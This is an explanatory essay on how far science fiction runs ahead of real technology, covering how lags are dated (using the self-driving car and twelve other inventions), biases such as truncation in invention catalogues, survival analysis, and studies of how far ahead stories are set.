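# The lag between science fiction and real technology, and its use in forecasting advanced AI

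## What it means for fiction to be ahead of technology

Speculative fiction tells stories that depend on something that does not yet exist. Science fiction is the branch presented as somewhat scientifically plausible. For more than a century, its writers have described machines before engineers built them, including the mobile phone, the tablet computer and the self-driving car. The time between the story and the machine is technology's lag behind fiction, or fiction's lead over technology. A long record of such leads might suggest that stories contain information about future technology, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they do depends first on how one measures the lead. The self-driving car is a convenient test case because it has a long history both in fiction and on the road.

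### The self-driving car, dated several ways

In Robert Heinlein's novel *Methuselah's Children* (1941), a woman sets her car's controls for a destination, joins a high-speed stream of vehicles when the traffic control finds a gap, and naps until an alarm warns her to resume control. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Imperial Earth* (1976), an old car's computer senses an exit and leaves the parkway, and a character takes the steering lever only when the road becomes a grassy track. Real self-driving cars reached public roads in the 2010s, and in 2012 Nevada issued Google a licence plate for the first registered one (Weber, *Where to?*, 2014). Measured to that date, Heinlein was 71 years ahead of the technology and Clarke was 36.

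The "first depiction" of a technology in fiction can only mean the earliest known one. The Computer History Museum's *Where to Next?* names David H. Keller's "The Living Machine" (1935) as the earliest story about driverless cars that the museum could find. In it, old people cross the continent alone and parents send their children to school by driverless car. (The robotaxi company Waymo first let teenagers ride alone in 2025, about ninety years later.) But Werner Illing's German novel *Utopolis* (1930) already contains self-steering cars, with a prism at the front that exchanges signals with the traffic lights and an engraved city map, with a pointer, in place of the steering wheel. Further reading can only move the date of the first known depiction back, which lengthens fiction's measured lead over the technology.

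The date when driverless cars arrived is even harder to fix. In 1958 a General Motors car followed a wire in the surface of the company's test track for a mile. In 1977 a Japanese laboratory had a car that steered by camera. By 2014, Weber notes, the Navia, a driverless shuttle with a top speed of 12 miles an hour, was on sale for $250,000 for use on closed sites such as resorts. Patents add more dates but don't settle the question, because they cover parts of the machine. Toyota obtained one in 2016 for finding parking spaces, and Uber obtained one in 2019 for control by neural network. As for ordinary use, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. The table shows the lead, in years, for each pairing of story and event.

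| Story | Car follows a wire (1958) | Car steers by camera (1977) | Registered test car (2012) | Shuttle on sale (2014) | 500,000 paid rides a week (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illing, 1930 | 28 | 47 | 82 | 84 | 96 |
| Keller, 1935 | 23 | 42 | 77 | 79 | 91 |
| Heinlein, 1941 | 17 | 36 | 71 | 73 | 85 |
| Clarke, 1976 | −18 | 1 | 36 | 38 | 50 |

Depending on the pairing, fiction therefore led this one technology by as much as 96 years or trailed it by as much as 18. Some of these pairings are fairer than others. Heinlein's cars rely on traffic control outside the vehicle, so the General Motors experiment is their closest match, whereas Clarke puts the computer in the car. Neither writer's version has fully come true, because both automate the fast road and return control to a human on the small one, while Waymo does roughly the reverse. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty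 Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. In November, however, the company announced that it was withdrawing its cars from all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents, while continuing to test there with specialists (FOX 13, *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*). A strict reader could argue that Heinlein's prediction remains unfulfilled and that his lead is still growing.

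### Lag, setting distance and the accuracy of a date

The lag is a subtraction:

lag = year of realisation − year of first depiction

Realisation is the point at which a technology counts as real. This could be a prototype, a patent, a product on sale or common use, so a figure for the lag means little without the event used to measure it.

Historians of innovation have the same trouble dating real technologies. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, found no agreed quantitative definition of invention, market introduction or widespread use. They generally date invention to the first laboratory test, and widespread use to when the number of products in use first reaches 20 per cent of its peak, though they concede that 15 or even 50 per cent would be defensible. By these definitions, the median time from invention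 to widespread use for 13 technologies was 32 years. The liquid-crystal television took 20 years and the ordinary, human-driven car 69. Someone compiling lags between fiction and technology would therefore add about three decades to a typical lag by counting to common use instead of to the prototype. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009), in *Innovations' Origins*, measure from the initial concept, which comes earlier, and find that 29 radical innovations took an average of at least 50 years to reach the mass market.

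Common use is also a weak end point for a young technology because nobody knows what its peak will be. Where a technology is still growing, Gross and colleagues use the current number in use in place of the peak. If we apply this method to Waymo, with its 500,000 weekly rides as a crude substitute for cars in use, the 20 per cent threshold is 100,000 weekly rides. The service passed that level some time after May 2024, so widespread use has begun. But if the service later grows tenfold, the threshold will rise to a million weekly rides, and the current 500,000 will no longer count as widespread use. Anyone claiming that lags are getting shorter has to account for such shifting dates, as well as for truncation, the loss of long lags from a sample because too little time has passed for them to end.

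The lag can differ greatly from setting distance, the number of years between a story's release and the date when it is set. The hero of Hugo Gernsback's *Ralph 124C 41+*, which began to appear in 1911, lives in the year 2660 and uses a pulsed wave to find the position and speed of a spacecraft, much as radar does. The setting distance is 749 years. Armed forces adopted radar widely in the 1930s, so the lag is 24 years if we take 1935 as a round date.

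A third quantity is the error of the date in the story, taken as a prediction. It follows from the other two:

date in the story − year of realisation = setting distance − lag

For Gernsback's radar this comes to 749 − 24, or 725 years too late. That doesn't count against Gernsback, since a story set in 2660 implies only that the device exists by then, and often not even that. Ursula K. Le Guin, in her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, points out that the novel opens in "Ekumenical Year 1490–97" and asks whether the reader really believes it. By contrast, the date was part of the claim in the Futurama, the model landscape that General Motors built for the 1939 New York World's Fair, where visitors looked down on automated highways and were told that this was the world of 1960. If the registered car of 2012 counts as the realisation, the Futurama was 52 years too early, and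 the automated highways themselves never came.

### Coincidence, anticipation and influence

Suppose the dates are settled and a story did come first. It can still stand in quite different relations to the invention.

Often the writer and the inventor drew on the same science. Robert Watson-Watt, whose patents laid the groundwork for radar, had not read Gernsback and was astonished when someone later showed him the passage. The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had patented a device that detected ships and trains by reflected waves even before Gernsback described the idea. Heinlein's car also had precedents. *Popular Science* published a design for automatic roads in 1938, and a carmaker promoted the Futurama a year later, two years before Heinlein's novel and 73 years before Google's car. Elizabeth Stanway, in the University of Warwick's *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration*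 (2026), thinks this is the usual explanation of science fiction's successes. She considers rockets, nuclear weapons and networked telephones reasonable extensions of trends that an attentive person could already see.

In the rarer and more interesting case of anticipation, or foresight, a writer reasons further than most contemporaries from the same evidence. Nevil Shute, who had spent years as an aeronautical engineer, based his novel *No Highway* (1948) on the danger of metal fatigue in aircraft, and several aeroplanes later crashed because of it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* entry gives this example and attributes such successes to good research. The line between anticipation and coincidence is blurred, and a single success seldom shows which one it was.

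Finally, a story may have generative influence, meaning that it helps bring the invention about. A much-repeated example is the physicist Leo Szilard's debt to H. G. Wells in thinking about nuclear chain reactions. *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) lists the self-driving car among the fictional ideas that have shaped research goals and whole industries.

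Some of these relations are much more useful to a forecaster than others. If a story and an invention share a cause, the forecaster learns more from that cause, the patents and experiments the writer was reading about. The story adds at most some evidence of what informed people then thought possible. A forecaster would like to find anticipation, but it helps only if one can identify the far-sighted writers beforehand, and for that their failures matter as much as their successes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reckons there are a dozen wrong predictions for every correct one. That figure is rhetorical, but one cannot refute it with a list of successes alone. Influence may show what engineers and investors will try to build, but not whether it can work or when. It also makes the story weaker evidence of the writer's insight, since the prediction came true partly because of the story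 itself.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast is a claim about the future that events can prove right or wrong. It has to describe an outcome precisely enough that people who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it happened. It needs a date, because without one it can never be proved wrong. It should also include a probability, because very little about the future is certain.

Heinlein's scene supplies none of these. Someone could turn it into a forecast, such as a 30 per cent probability that by the end of 2000 at least one in ten car journeys in the United States would take place with nobody steering, but they would have to add every number themselves. The novel does not indicate whether such cars are likely or merely convenient for the plot, and the choice of threshold determines whether the claim is bold or safe. The date matters just as much, because a prediction cannot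 be tested if its date keeps moving. For most of a century, enthusiasts have said that the driverless car is about twenty years away.

A forecast that states a probability can be scored. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and lower is better. Over many forecasts, both timid and overconfident forecasters get worse scores. A story in which the cars exist states no probability to score. Treating it as a forecast of 100 per cent would be unfair to the author, and the critic would have to invent any other figure.

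Foresight, in the technical sense, is organised thinking about several possible futures, and it need not estimate how likely each one is. A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold. Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021) describes good scenario work as choosing futures that usefully challenge how people understand the present, to inform a particular decision. A planning team could gain from a scenario that never happens if working through it revealed a weakness in the plan. Fiction suits foresight better than it suits forecasting, and since the 1960s governments and companies have invited novelists to advise them. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert mention Ray Bradbury, Isaac Asimov and Clarke at sessions of the RAND Corporation, the American policy institute. The drawback is that a foresight exercise can succeed without any of its futures occurring, which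 makes it hard to tell a useful exercise from one the participants merely enjoyed.

### The objection that science fiction does not predict

Many writers and critics would say that measuring how far fiction runs ahead of technology misses the point. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the most widespread false belief about the genre is that it is a predictive literature. It acknowledges that Gernsback wanted his magazines to depict the future accurately, but adds that very few of the stories he published did. Writers describe what could happen, often as a warning. This makes their accuracy hard to score, because a warning that people heed will look like a failed prediction.

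Le Guin argues that science fiction describes the present. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she writes. She says a novel may be a thought experiment, in which the writer changes one thing and sees what follows, and the future in it is a metaphor. She also complains that strict extrapolation nearly always leads to the end of human liberty or the end of life. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert make a related criticism of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people always wanted AI and cited its long history in science fiction. They think Altman treats the machines in these stories as predictions and ignores the social questions that writers used them to raise.

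These arguments about purpose do not quite settle what a reader can learn from fiction, because a writer who is not trying to be right may be right anyway. The moon shot in Jules Verne's 1865 novel launches from a spot very close to Cape Canaveral, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes to coincidence. But purpose does affect which futures writers describe. If Le Guin is right about where extrapolation leads, the number of catastrophes in fiction is poor evidence of how probable catastrophe is.

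Stanway's position allows fiction more predictive value, since stories that extrapolate from real trends should be right about as far as the trends hold. Stanway tested the limits of this with an April Fools' paper that used pulp magazines to predict which constellations harbour life. Andromeda, Draco and Cygnus scored well. Stanway explains that the method is flawed because astronomers now know of whole classes of planet that nobody in the twentieth century imagined, and writers could not have discovered them by reading carefully.

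The same difficulty applies to superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Heinlein had never seen a self-driving car, but he and his readers knew what competent driving looked like. Writers have no comparable knowledge of a mind far above the human level, and according to Vinge's Law, they cannot create a realistic character much more intelligent than themselves.

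## Dated lists of fictional inventions and their real counterparts

Many people have compiled lists of inventions from science fiction, often pairing each story with a real device and dating both. Most compilers chose their entries for purposes other than measuring how far fiction runs ahead of technology, so the gaps between the dates may be a poor measure of that lead.

### How the catalogues came about

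Genrikh Altshuller, a Soviet engineer, started the first systematic catalogue of science fiction ideas in 1964. He registered dozens of patents and wrote science fiction under the name Altov, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Altov, Genrikh*. His *Levels of Narrative Ideas* (Al'tov, 1978) puts the catalogue, called the Register, at some 3,000 entries. In *The Power of Fantasy*, Altshuller says it has 12 classes, 75 subclasses, 406 groups and 2,360 subgroups, and covers almost all the interesting ideas in the genre.

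Altshuller built the Register to find out how writers arrive at new ideas. He concluded that a theme can develop through four levels, which he illustrated with examples such as the spacesuit. A writer starts with a single suit, then imagines many of them, then alters the human body so that it needs no suit, and finally changes the surroundings so that nobody needs protection, for instance by filling the space between the planets with gas. This analysis doesn't require knowing when an invention was realised. Altshuller did sometimes give a lag, noting for example that a French engineer patented the double-hulled submarine 30 years after Jules Verne described it, but he picked his examples to persuade engineers that science fiction was worth reading.

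Scores for individual writers also circulate, often under Altshuller's name. Verne is usually said to have made 108 predictions, of which 64, or 59 per cent, have come true, and people quote similar totals for H. G. Wells and the Soviet novelist Alexander Belyaev. Neither of Altshuller's two essays contains any of these totals. Kondrashov, in *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?*, attributes the Verne count to unnamed experts and doesn't explain what counts as one prediction or when it has come true. The examples include the escalator, organ transplants and a flight to the Moon, but nobody can check the count without the full list of predictions.

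Pavel Amnuel, a writer who worked with Altshuller on a scale for rating the novelty of science fiction ideas, gives his own dated list in *Scientific and technical forecasting in futurology and science fiction literature*. It contains 35 works from 1870 to 2024 whose ideas he considers qualitatively new. Fifteen are by Amnuel, five are by Altshuller and two are by Altshuller's wife, Valentina Zhuravleva. Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" is the only work from 1968 onwards by anyone other than these three. The list therefore represents Amnuel's circle better than it represents the genre, though to his credit he includes many ideas with no real counterpart, such as programming a neutron star as a giant computer.

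The popular catalogues draw on many more writers. The website Technovelgy matches inventions in stories with news of similar real devices. Volunteers maintain another online list, which covers 116 written works and a handful of films. Its first entry is a space rocket by Cyrano de Bergerac from 1657. The volunteers reject the waterbed, often credited to Robert Heinlein, because it already existed in the nineteenth century. They also leave out technologies that are not yet widely available, so the list excludes fictional inventions with no real counterpart.

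The telephone company AT&T made its infographic for a marketing promotion (Alterman, 2012, *The 'Fiction to Reality Infographic' Shows the Difference in Time*). The infographic gave the videophone a lag of 80 years, from 1926 to Skype's success in 2006, even though AT&T had demonstrated its own videophone, the Picturephone, in 1964. It gave cloning a lag of only three years, which is also doubtful, because the volunteers trace cloning to a 1921 story by Clement Fezandié, 75 years before the birth of Dolly the sheep.

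Compilers also borrow from one another. The World Economic Forum's *Here are 15 sci-fi books that actually predicted the future* (2018) took its inspiration from an earlier infographic of successful predictions. It begins with Jonathan Swift and the two moons of Mars, which are a discovery rather than an invention. ZME Science and Huxley's *25 prophecies from books that were ahead of their time* both give voicemail a lag of 57 years, but one list may well have copied the other, so their agreement adds little confidence in the figure.

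### Twelve technologies

The table below pairs twelve technologies with early stories that describe them. Each lag ends at the first working example or public use where possible, but at the patent for the double hull and at wide availability for voicemail.

| Technology | Story | Real event | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial satellite | Hale, "The Brick Moon", 1869 | Sputnik 1, 1957 | 88 |
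| Double-hulled submarine | Verne, *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, 1870 | French patent, about 1900 | 30 |
| Powered aircraft | Verne, *Robur the Conqueror*, 1886 | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 17 |
| Credit card | Bellamy, *Looking Backward*, 1888 | Diners Club card, 1950 | 62 |
| Videophone | "In the Year 2889", 1889 | AT&T Picturephone, 1964 | 75 |
| Laser | Wells, *The War of the Worlds*, 1897 | Maiman's laser, 1960 | 63 |
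| Tank | Wells, "The Land Ironclads", 1903 | Battle of the Somme, 1916 | 13 |
| Atomic bomb | Wells, *The World Set Free*, 1914 | Trinity test, 1945 | 31 |
| Voicemail | Wells, *Men Like Gods*, 1923 | Wide availability, 1980 | 57 |
| Mobile phone | Belyaev, *The Struggle in Space*, 1928 | First call from a handheld phone, 1973 | 45 |
| Tablet computer | Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, 1968 | iPad, 2010 | 42 |
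| Computer virus | Benford, "The Scarred Man", 1970 | Creeper program, 1971 | 1 |

The lags range from 1 to 88 years, with a median of 43.5 and a mean of about 44. They are spread widely across that range and don't cluster around a typical value.

Several dates in the published lists are wrong. Carleton University's *Future Imperfect* dates "The Brick Moon" to 1899, thirty years after it began to appear in the *Atlantic Monthly*, which would cut the lag from 88 years to 58. Amnuel places *Looking Backward* a year too early. Other differences are matters of judgment, as with the self-driving car. DW's *Jules Verne* (2025) pairs the Wright brothers with *Robur the Conqueror*, but the Russian writer Thaddeus Bulgarin had described aerial stagecoaches in 1824, and starting there raises the lag from 17 years to 79. The lag for the atomic bomb rises from 31 years to 50 if the first depiction is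 Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895), in which a mad scientist proposes to destroy the Earth with the energy in matter. Counting the tablet computer that GRiD Systems sold in 1989, instead of the iPad, halves the lag from Clarke's novel.

Compilers also have to decide how closely a fictional device must resemble the real one. Wells's Martians project invisible heat with a parabolic mirror, and *The Garin Death Ray* (1927) by Aleksey Tolstoy describes a beam that cuts through anything. Рымаренко (2017), in *Писатели-фантасты как генераторы научных идей*, points out that Wells did little more than name his device, whereas Tolstoy described how it was built. A compiler who requires such a description would count from Tolstoy's novel, which gives a lag of 33 years to the first laser, or 27 if the maser, the laser's microwave forerunner of 1954, is accepted as a match. Neither writer anticipated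 the physics that makes a laser work, so a strict compiler could leave them both out.

Some famous predictions have a negative lag because the invention came first. Ross Dawson's *Savvy sci-fi futurists* credits Margaret Cavendish's *The Blazing World* (1666) with predicting the submarine, two centuries before Verne, but Cornelis Drebbel had demonstrated one in the Thames in about 1620. The Pskov Library pairs the diving gear in Verne's 1870 novel with the aqualung of 1943, a lag of 73 years, and quotes a passage in which Verne's captain says he improved an existing French device. The volunteers start from a Belyaev novel of 1928, which would give a lag of 15 years. At the other extreme, Dawson matches Cyrano's rocket with Sputnik, a lag of 300 years. A compiler could therefore make fiction look far ahead or barely ahead by choosing which real dates to compare.

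### The inventions that never came

The table includes only technologies that now exist, so its twelve entries cannot show how often fictional inventions come true. Estimating that rate requires the total number of inventions that writers described, including those nobody has built, which a longer list of successes would not provide.

Failed predictions are easy to find. An essay in Scientific American's *Science Fiction* mentions robot cooks and maids, nuclear electricity too cheap to meter, colonies across the solar system and flying cars. Jet packs are a borderline case because they exist but burn too much fuel to be of much use. The essay's author once published a comic story in which a research centre spreads false ideas through the internet and other media to see how they travel. The story now looks like a prediction of fake news, but he insists he didn't foresee it and thinks most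 successful predictions in the genre are accidents. If so, the number of attempts matters a great deal, because enough guesses will produce some impressive successes by chance.

That essay estimates that science fiction has had as many misses as hits, which would be a hit rate of 50 per cent. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives a dozen failures for every success, or about 8 per cent, and the Verne count gives 59 per cent. The highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, and none comes with a list of hits and misses that a reader could check.

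Hit rates are easier to calculate for non-fiction, where the total number of predictions is clearer. According to the Wilson Quarterly, Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, counted dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) and found about 80 per cent of them at least partly right. Crabtree could check them one by one because Wells presented them as predictions. For the novels, somebody has to decide which inventions count as predictions. Smithsonian magazine's *The Many Futuristic Predictions of H.G. Wells That Came True* starts by admitting that the time machine and the invisible man have not arrived. Wells probably never expected either, and including them would lower his hit rate without showing much about his foresight.

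The lists also omit real inventions that no story anticipated. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the transistor as an example and adds that writers were so taken with robots that they hardly noticed the computer until it was becoming commonplace. Without such cases, readers can't estimate how likely a new technology is to have appeared in a story beforehand. This is different from the chance that a fictional invention will become real, which depends on counting the unfulfilled ones. Science fiction could anticipate most new technologies simply by describing almost everything, even if few of its inventions became real.

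### The HSE University database

A project at HSE University in Moscow partly addresses this problem by recording fictional products whether or not real versions exist. *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction*, by Maibakh, describes the project's database of more than 100 works by writers from 17 countries. Each work had to be science fiction from 1990 or later and meet at least two of six criteria: awards, a place on bestseller lists, adaptations, at least three translations, at least two editions, or a print run of 100,000. The researchers excluded fantasy and other work that does not aim at scientific plausibility.

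Researchers asked a large language model to list, describe and classify the technologies in every 100 pages of each book, then checked the results by hand. More than 20 people worked on the database, which contains over 1,300 products. They told the model to list at least five to ten technologies per 100 pages, so the number from each book partly reflects its length. Neal Stephenson, who writes very long novels, has the most, with 105 products, or 7.8 per cent of the total.

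The model also rated each product's feasibility from 1 (least likely to be realised) to 5 (already exists). The average ratings for each class were as follows.

| Class of technology | Average feasibility |
|---|---|
| Media | 4.03 |
| Education and finance | 3.42 to 3.40 |
| Entertainment, protection and transport | 3.36 to 3.21 |
| Surveillance, agriculture, health, personal devices, robotics and energy | 3.17 to 3.09 |

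Products that depend on breakthroughs in physics, such as control over space, time or matter, rank lower. Among authors with at least ten products, Michael Crichton has the highest average score, 3.94 from 16 products. Nicola Griffith follows with 3.70 from 10, Omar El Akkad with 3.62 from 13, Andy Weir with 3.52 from 27 and Kim Stanley Robinson with 3.48 from 29. Maibakh attributes high scores to technical knowledge and near-future settings. This explanation is plausible for Crichton and Weir, but with so few products per author, the ranking could easily change.

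A separate classification sorts the products into realistic, hypothetical (conceivable but not yet real) and fantastical. In the ten largest markets, between 41 and 66 per cent of products are hypothetical. The realistic share is 50.7 per cent for personal security and 42.5 per cent for surveillance and detection, but 3.8 per cent for interplanetary travel and 3.7 per cent for digital consciousness. The largest markets are interactive data platforms, with 106 products, and autonomous weapons, with 104. Mass transit has 54 and entertainment 43.

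When the researchers sorted the fictional products by the need they serve, the largest group was war with advanced or autonomous weapons, with 68 products. Next were fast personal travel on or near Earth (50), manipulating genes (47), delegating background work to AI (46), enhancing the body (46) and physical work by remote or modular robots (42). Science fiction authors tend to treat restoring a lost ability as realistic and enhancing a normal one as speculative. They present information technology and personal devices favourably more often than other classes, are ambivalent about biotechnology and are most negative about military technology. In the stories, 25.9 per cent of autonomous weaponry products have a positive influence on society, compared with 45.3 per cent of data platform products.

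In the 1990s, 30.1 per cent of the products were for consumers, 29.4 per cent for business and 25.1 per cent for government. By the 2010s and 2020s, government had the largest share, at 31.6 per cent, and the consumer share had fallen to between 24 and 25 per cent. Fantastical technologies peaked around the turn of the century, and depictions have since become more grounded. The themes also changed, from machines replacing people in the 1990s to AI being integrated into society in the 2020s.

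Maibakh presents these results as preliminary and reports no lags. The feasibility scores are judgments, not observations of what has been realised. A score of 4.03 does not mean that four-fifths of the media products exist, because a product can get a 4 for seeming likely. The model was told to rely only on the text of the book, so its ratings did not come from a search for real counterparts, although the researchers recorded similar existing technologies in a separate field. Maibakh still takes the ranking as evidence of where science fiction has been most predictive, but it could equally show which kinds of technology sound feasible to a language model and its human checkers.

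### Why the lead seems to shrink

Even if a compiler listed every fictional invention that has become real, and solved all but one of these problems of dating and selection, the list would appear to show that the lead is shrinking. It would appear to show this even if the lead had never shrunk.

If every fictional invention eventually came true, with lags spread evenly from 10 to 90 years regardless of the story's date, then by 2026 all the inventions in stories from 1930 would have arrived, with a mean lag of 50 years. Of the inventions in stories from 1986, only those with lags of 10 to 40 years would have arrived, and their mean lag would be 25 years. For stories from 2006, the lags would run from 10 to 20 years, with a mean of 15.

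| Year of story | Lags that have ended by 2026 | Mean lag | Share realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 10 to 90 years | 50 | 100% |
| 1950 | 10 to 76 years | 43 | 82.5% |
| 1966 | 10 to 60 years | 35 | 62.5% |
| 1986 | 10 to 40 years | 25 | 37.5% |
| 2006 | 10 to 20 years | 15 | 12.5% |

For stories from 1936 onward, the mean lag falls by half a year for each year later the story appeared. Truncation causes the entire fall; technology has not sped up, and writers have not become less imaginative. The last column shows this, but a list of successes has no such column because it omits inventions that have not yet been built.

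The volunteers' list thins out over time, as one would expect. It includes 18 written works from the 1950s, 10 from the 1960s, 8 from the 1970s and 5 from the 1980s. The only later one is a Verne novel published in 1994, 131 years after he wrote it. Truncation probably doesn't explain all of this. If lags were spread evenly from 10 to 90 years, about a quarter of the inventions from the mid-1990s would exist by now. Volunteers may know the classics better than recent novels, and they look for first depictions, so older writers get the credit for many of the obvious devices.

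Sorting the cases by year of realisation means that every invention on the list is complete, but it creates the opposite error, making the lag appear to grow over time. Suppose that lags are again spread evenly, from 10 to 90 years, and that science fiction began in 1860 and produced the same number of inventions every year. A technology realised in 1900 can have a lag of at most 40 years, so the mean for that year is 25. For 1930 the maximum is 70 years and the mean is 40. From 1950 onwards the full range is possible and the mean stays at 50. The mean lag therefore doubles between 1900 and 1950 even though the underlying spread has not changed. In practice the number of stories also grew, which gives each year of realisation more recent stories to match and lowers its mean. The result therefore depends on the history of publishing as well as on the speed of technology.

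The twelve technologies above show both errors. When they are ordered by date of story, the mean lag is 56 years for the first six and 32 for the last six. When they are ordered by date of realisation, it is 40 years for the first six and 47 for the last six. The lag therefore appears to shrink or grow depending on the ordering. Twelve hand-picked cases are far too few to establish which is happening, but thousands of cases chosen in the same way would produce the same errors.

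### How to measure a trend

A sound study would start from the stories, chosen without regard to which inventions came true. A researcher could draw stories at random from a bibliography for each decade and record every invention in them. Because the outcomes for old stories are already known, different people should list the inventions and judge whether they exist. The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as realised, for example that an ordinary customer can buy the product, and apply that test to every decade.

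The simplest measure is the share of inventions realised within a fixed number of years. In the imaginary case above, 12.5 per cent are realised within 20 years, whether the story dates from 1930, 1986 or 2006. Within 40 years the share is 37.5 per cent for both 1930 and 1986, and nobody can calculate it yet for 2006. A rise in the share from one decade to the next would be evidence of a real change, because all the inventions would have had the same amount of time to be realised.

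A fixed period wastes some information, since it ignores anything that happens after the cut-off. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes fuller use of it. An invention that has not arrived stays in the data as "still unrealised after so many years" and leaves the calculation only when the observations run out. The usual estimate of the share still unrealised after t years is

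S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where, for each period up to t, n is the number of unrealised inventions still under observation at the start and d is the number realised during the period.

A list might contain 80 inventions from 1986 and 80 from 2006, with the lags in each group spread evenly from 10 to 90 years. In the first 20 years, 10 from each group are realised, leaving 140 of the 160, or 87.5 per cent, unrealised. Observation of the 2006 group ends there. Of the 70 remaining from 1986, another 20 are realised in the next 20 years. Multiplying 140/160 by 50/70 gives 62.5 per cent still unrealised after 40 years, which is correct for this spread of lags. The calculation therefore uses the data from the recent stories without making the lag look shorter. To test for a trend, one would calculate a separate curve for each decade and compare the curves over the years they have in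 common.

Some fictional inventions will never be built. If writers turned from time machines to better telephones, the share realised within 30 years would rise even if engineers worked no faster. The HSE finding that fantastical technologies peaked around 2000 suggests that the mix does change. A study would therefore have to compare similar kinds of invention, perhaps by classifying them from the text alone before anyone looked up their outcomes.

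None of the catalogues described above gives survival curves or the share of inventions realised within a fixed period, but two of them could provide data for calculating these. Altshuller recorded the ideas in his Register decades ago, when nobody knew how most of them would turn out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the Register unpublished, but the Official G.S. Altshuller Foundation, which grew out of his archive, lists it on its website. Someone could score its entries now, though Altshuller selected the ideas he found interesting.

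The HSE database is smaller and more recent, and already has a publication year for each product. Its selection rules may favour inventions that came true, because this may be part of why a novel gains editions and adaptations. Maibakh says one of the project's next tasks is to mark which products have been implemented. If the researchers also record the year each product was realised, they could compare the share realised within 20 years for books from the early 1990s with the share for books up to 2006.

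## How far ahead writers set their stories

Nobody has yet gathered the data that would show whether technology's lag behind fiction is shrinking. Setting distance, the time between a story's release and the events it depicts, is much easier to measure. Both dates are usually known as soon as the story appears, so truncation doesn't distort the figures for recent work. Many critics believe setting distance has fallen in recent decades because technology now changes too fast for writers to see far ahead. If so, that might be a sign that fiction is losing its lead.

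### The io9 sample

In 2012 two researchers dated the settings of more than 250 books, films, television programmes and comics released between 1880 and 2010. The journalist Annalee Newitz sorted the works into three bands for io9's *A Chart that Reveals How Science Fiction Futures Changed Over Time*. The near future ran to 50 years after release, the middle future from 51 to 500 years, and the far future beyond that. Newitz calls these limits slightly arbitrary. The 50-year limit was meant to capture stories that are really about the present, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The 500-year limit separated *The Time Machine* from stories such as *Star Trek*, whose people are still recognisably like us.

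The middle future was the most popular setting overall, often 100 to 200 years ahead. Far-future stories peaked in the 1930s. Near-future stories were unusually common in the 1900s, the 1970s and the 1980s, and their share rose gradually after the 1940s. In the 1990s, the cartoon *Futurama* was one of the only far-future works in the sample. The trend reversed in the 2000s with a burst of far-future stories, many of them about beings who have replaced or outgrown humans.

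Newitz suggests that rapid technological change drew attention to the near future, as with the telephone and the car in the 1900s and the personal computer in the 1980s. Hard times are a less convincing cause, since far-future stories became more common in the 1930s and near-future stories in the 1970s. The history of publishing explains some of the peaks at least as well. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Near Future*, a British debate about rearmament led to George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) and then to decades of stories about the next war. Early pulp magazines mostly ran adventures set in remote eras. *The futures of SF* (2012), a post on a website about the pulps, notes that Newitz spends little time on the 1930s, when far-future stories were most common.

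The sample is also small, with an average of about 19 works per decade. If the true share of far-future stories had always been 30 per cent, random samples of 19 would still range from about 10 to 50 per cent. Some of the peaks may therefore be due to chance.

### A sample ten times as large

*Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction* (Wythoff and Leane, 2025) lists release and setting dates for 2,552 works from 1733 to 2024. Wythoff and Leane collected the data from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, then checked the dates by hand. They included works set at least a year after their release, whether or not anyone called them science fiction.

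| Setting distance | Share of works |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 25% |
| 11 to 50 years | 33% |
| 51 to 100 years | 11% |
| More than 100 years | 31% |

The median is therefore somewhere between 10 and 50 years, well short of io9's middle future. About 94 per cent of Wythoff and Leane's works came out after 1945, and 65 per cent are films, television or video games, while only 30 per cent are prose. A sample with more novels from the 1890s and 1930s could easily have a different median, so the gap doesn't mean that either team made a mistake.

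The dataset depends, too, on Wikipedia's volunteer editors, 80 per cent of whom identify as men, because they decide which works have an entry. The method also favours stories with a definite date. Wythoff and Leane found some missing dates in interviews, on posters and in fans' calculations, but they acknowledge that an author may want the future to be indefinite. Authors can more easily leave the date vague when a story is set thousands of years from now, so the dataset probably undercounts distant settings.

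Stories that span many years are also hard to assign to a single date. Wythoff and Leane usually take the median of the years depicted. For Stephen Baxter's *Ring* (1994), which alternates between the year 3951 and the year 5,000,000, the median is the year 2,501,975, in which nothing in the book happens. Such cases hardly affect the shares in the table, but they would badly distort an average.

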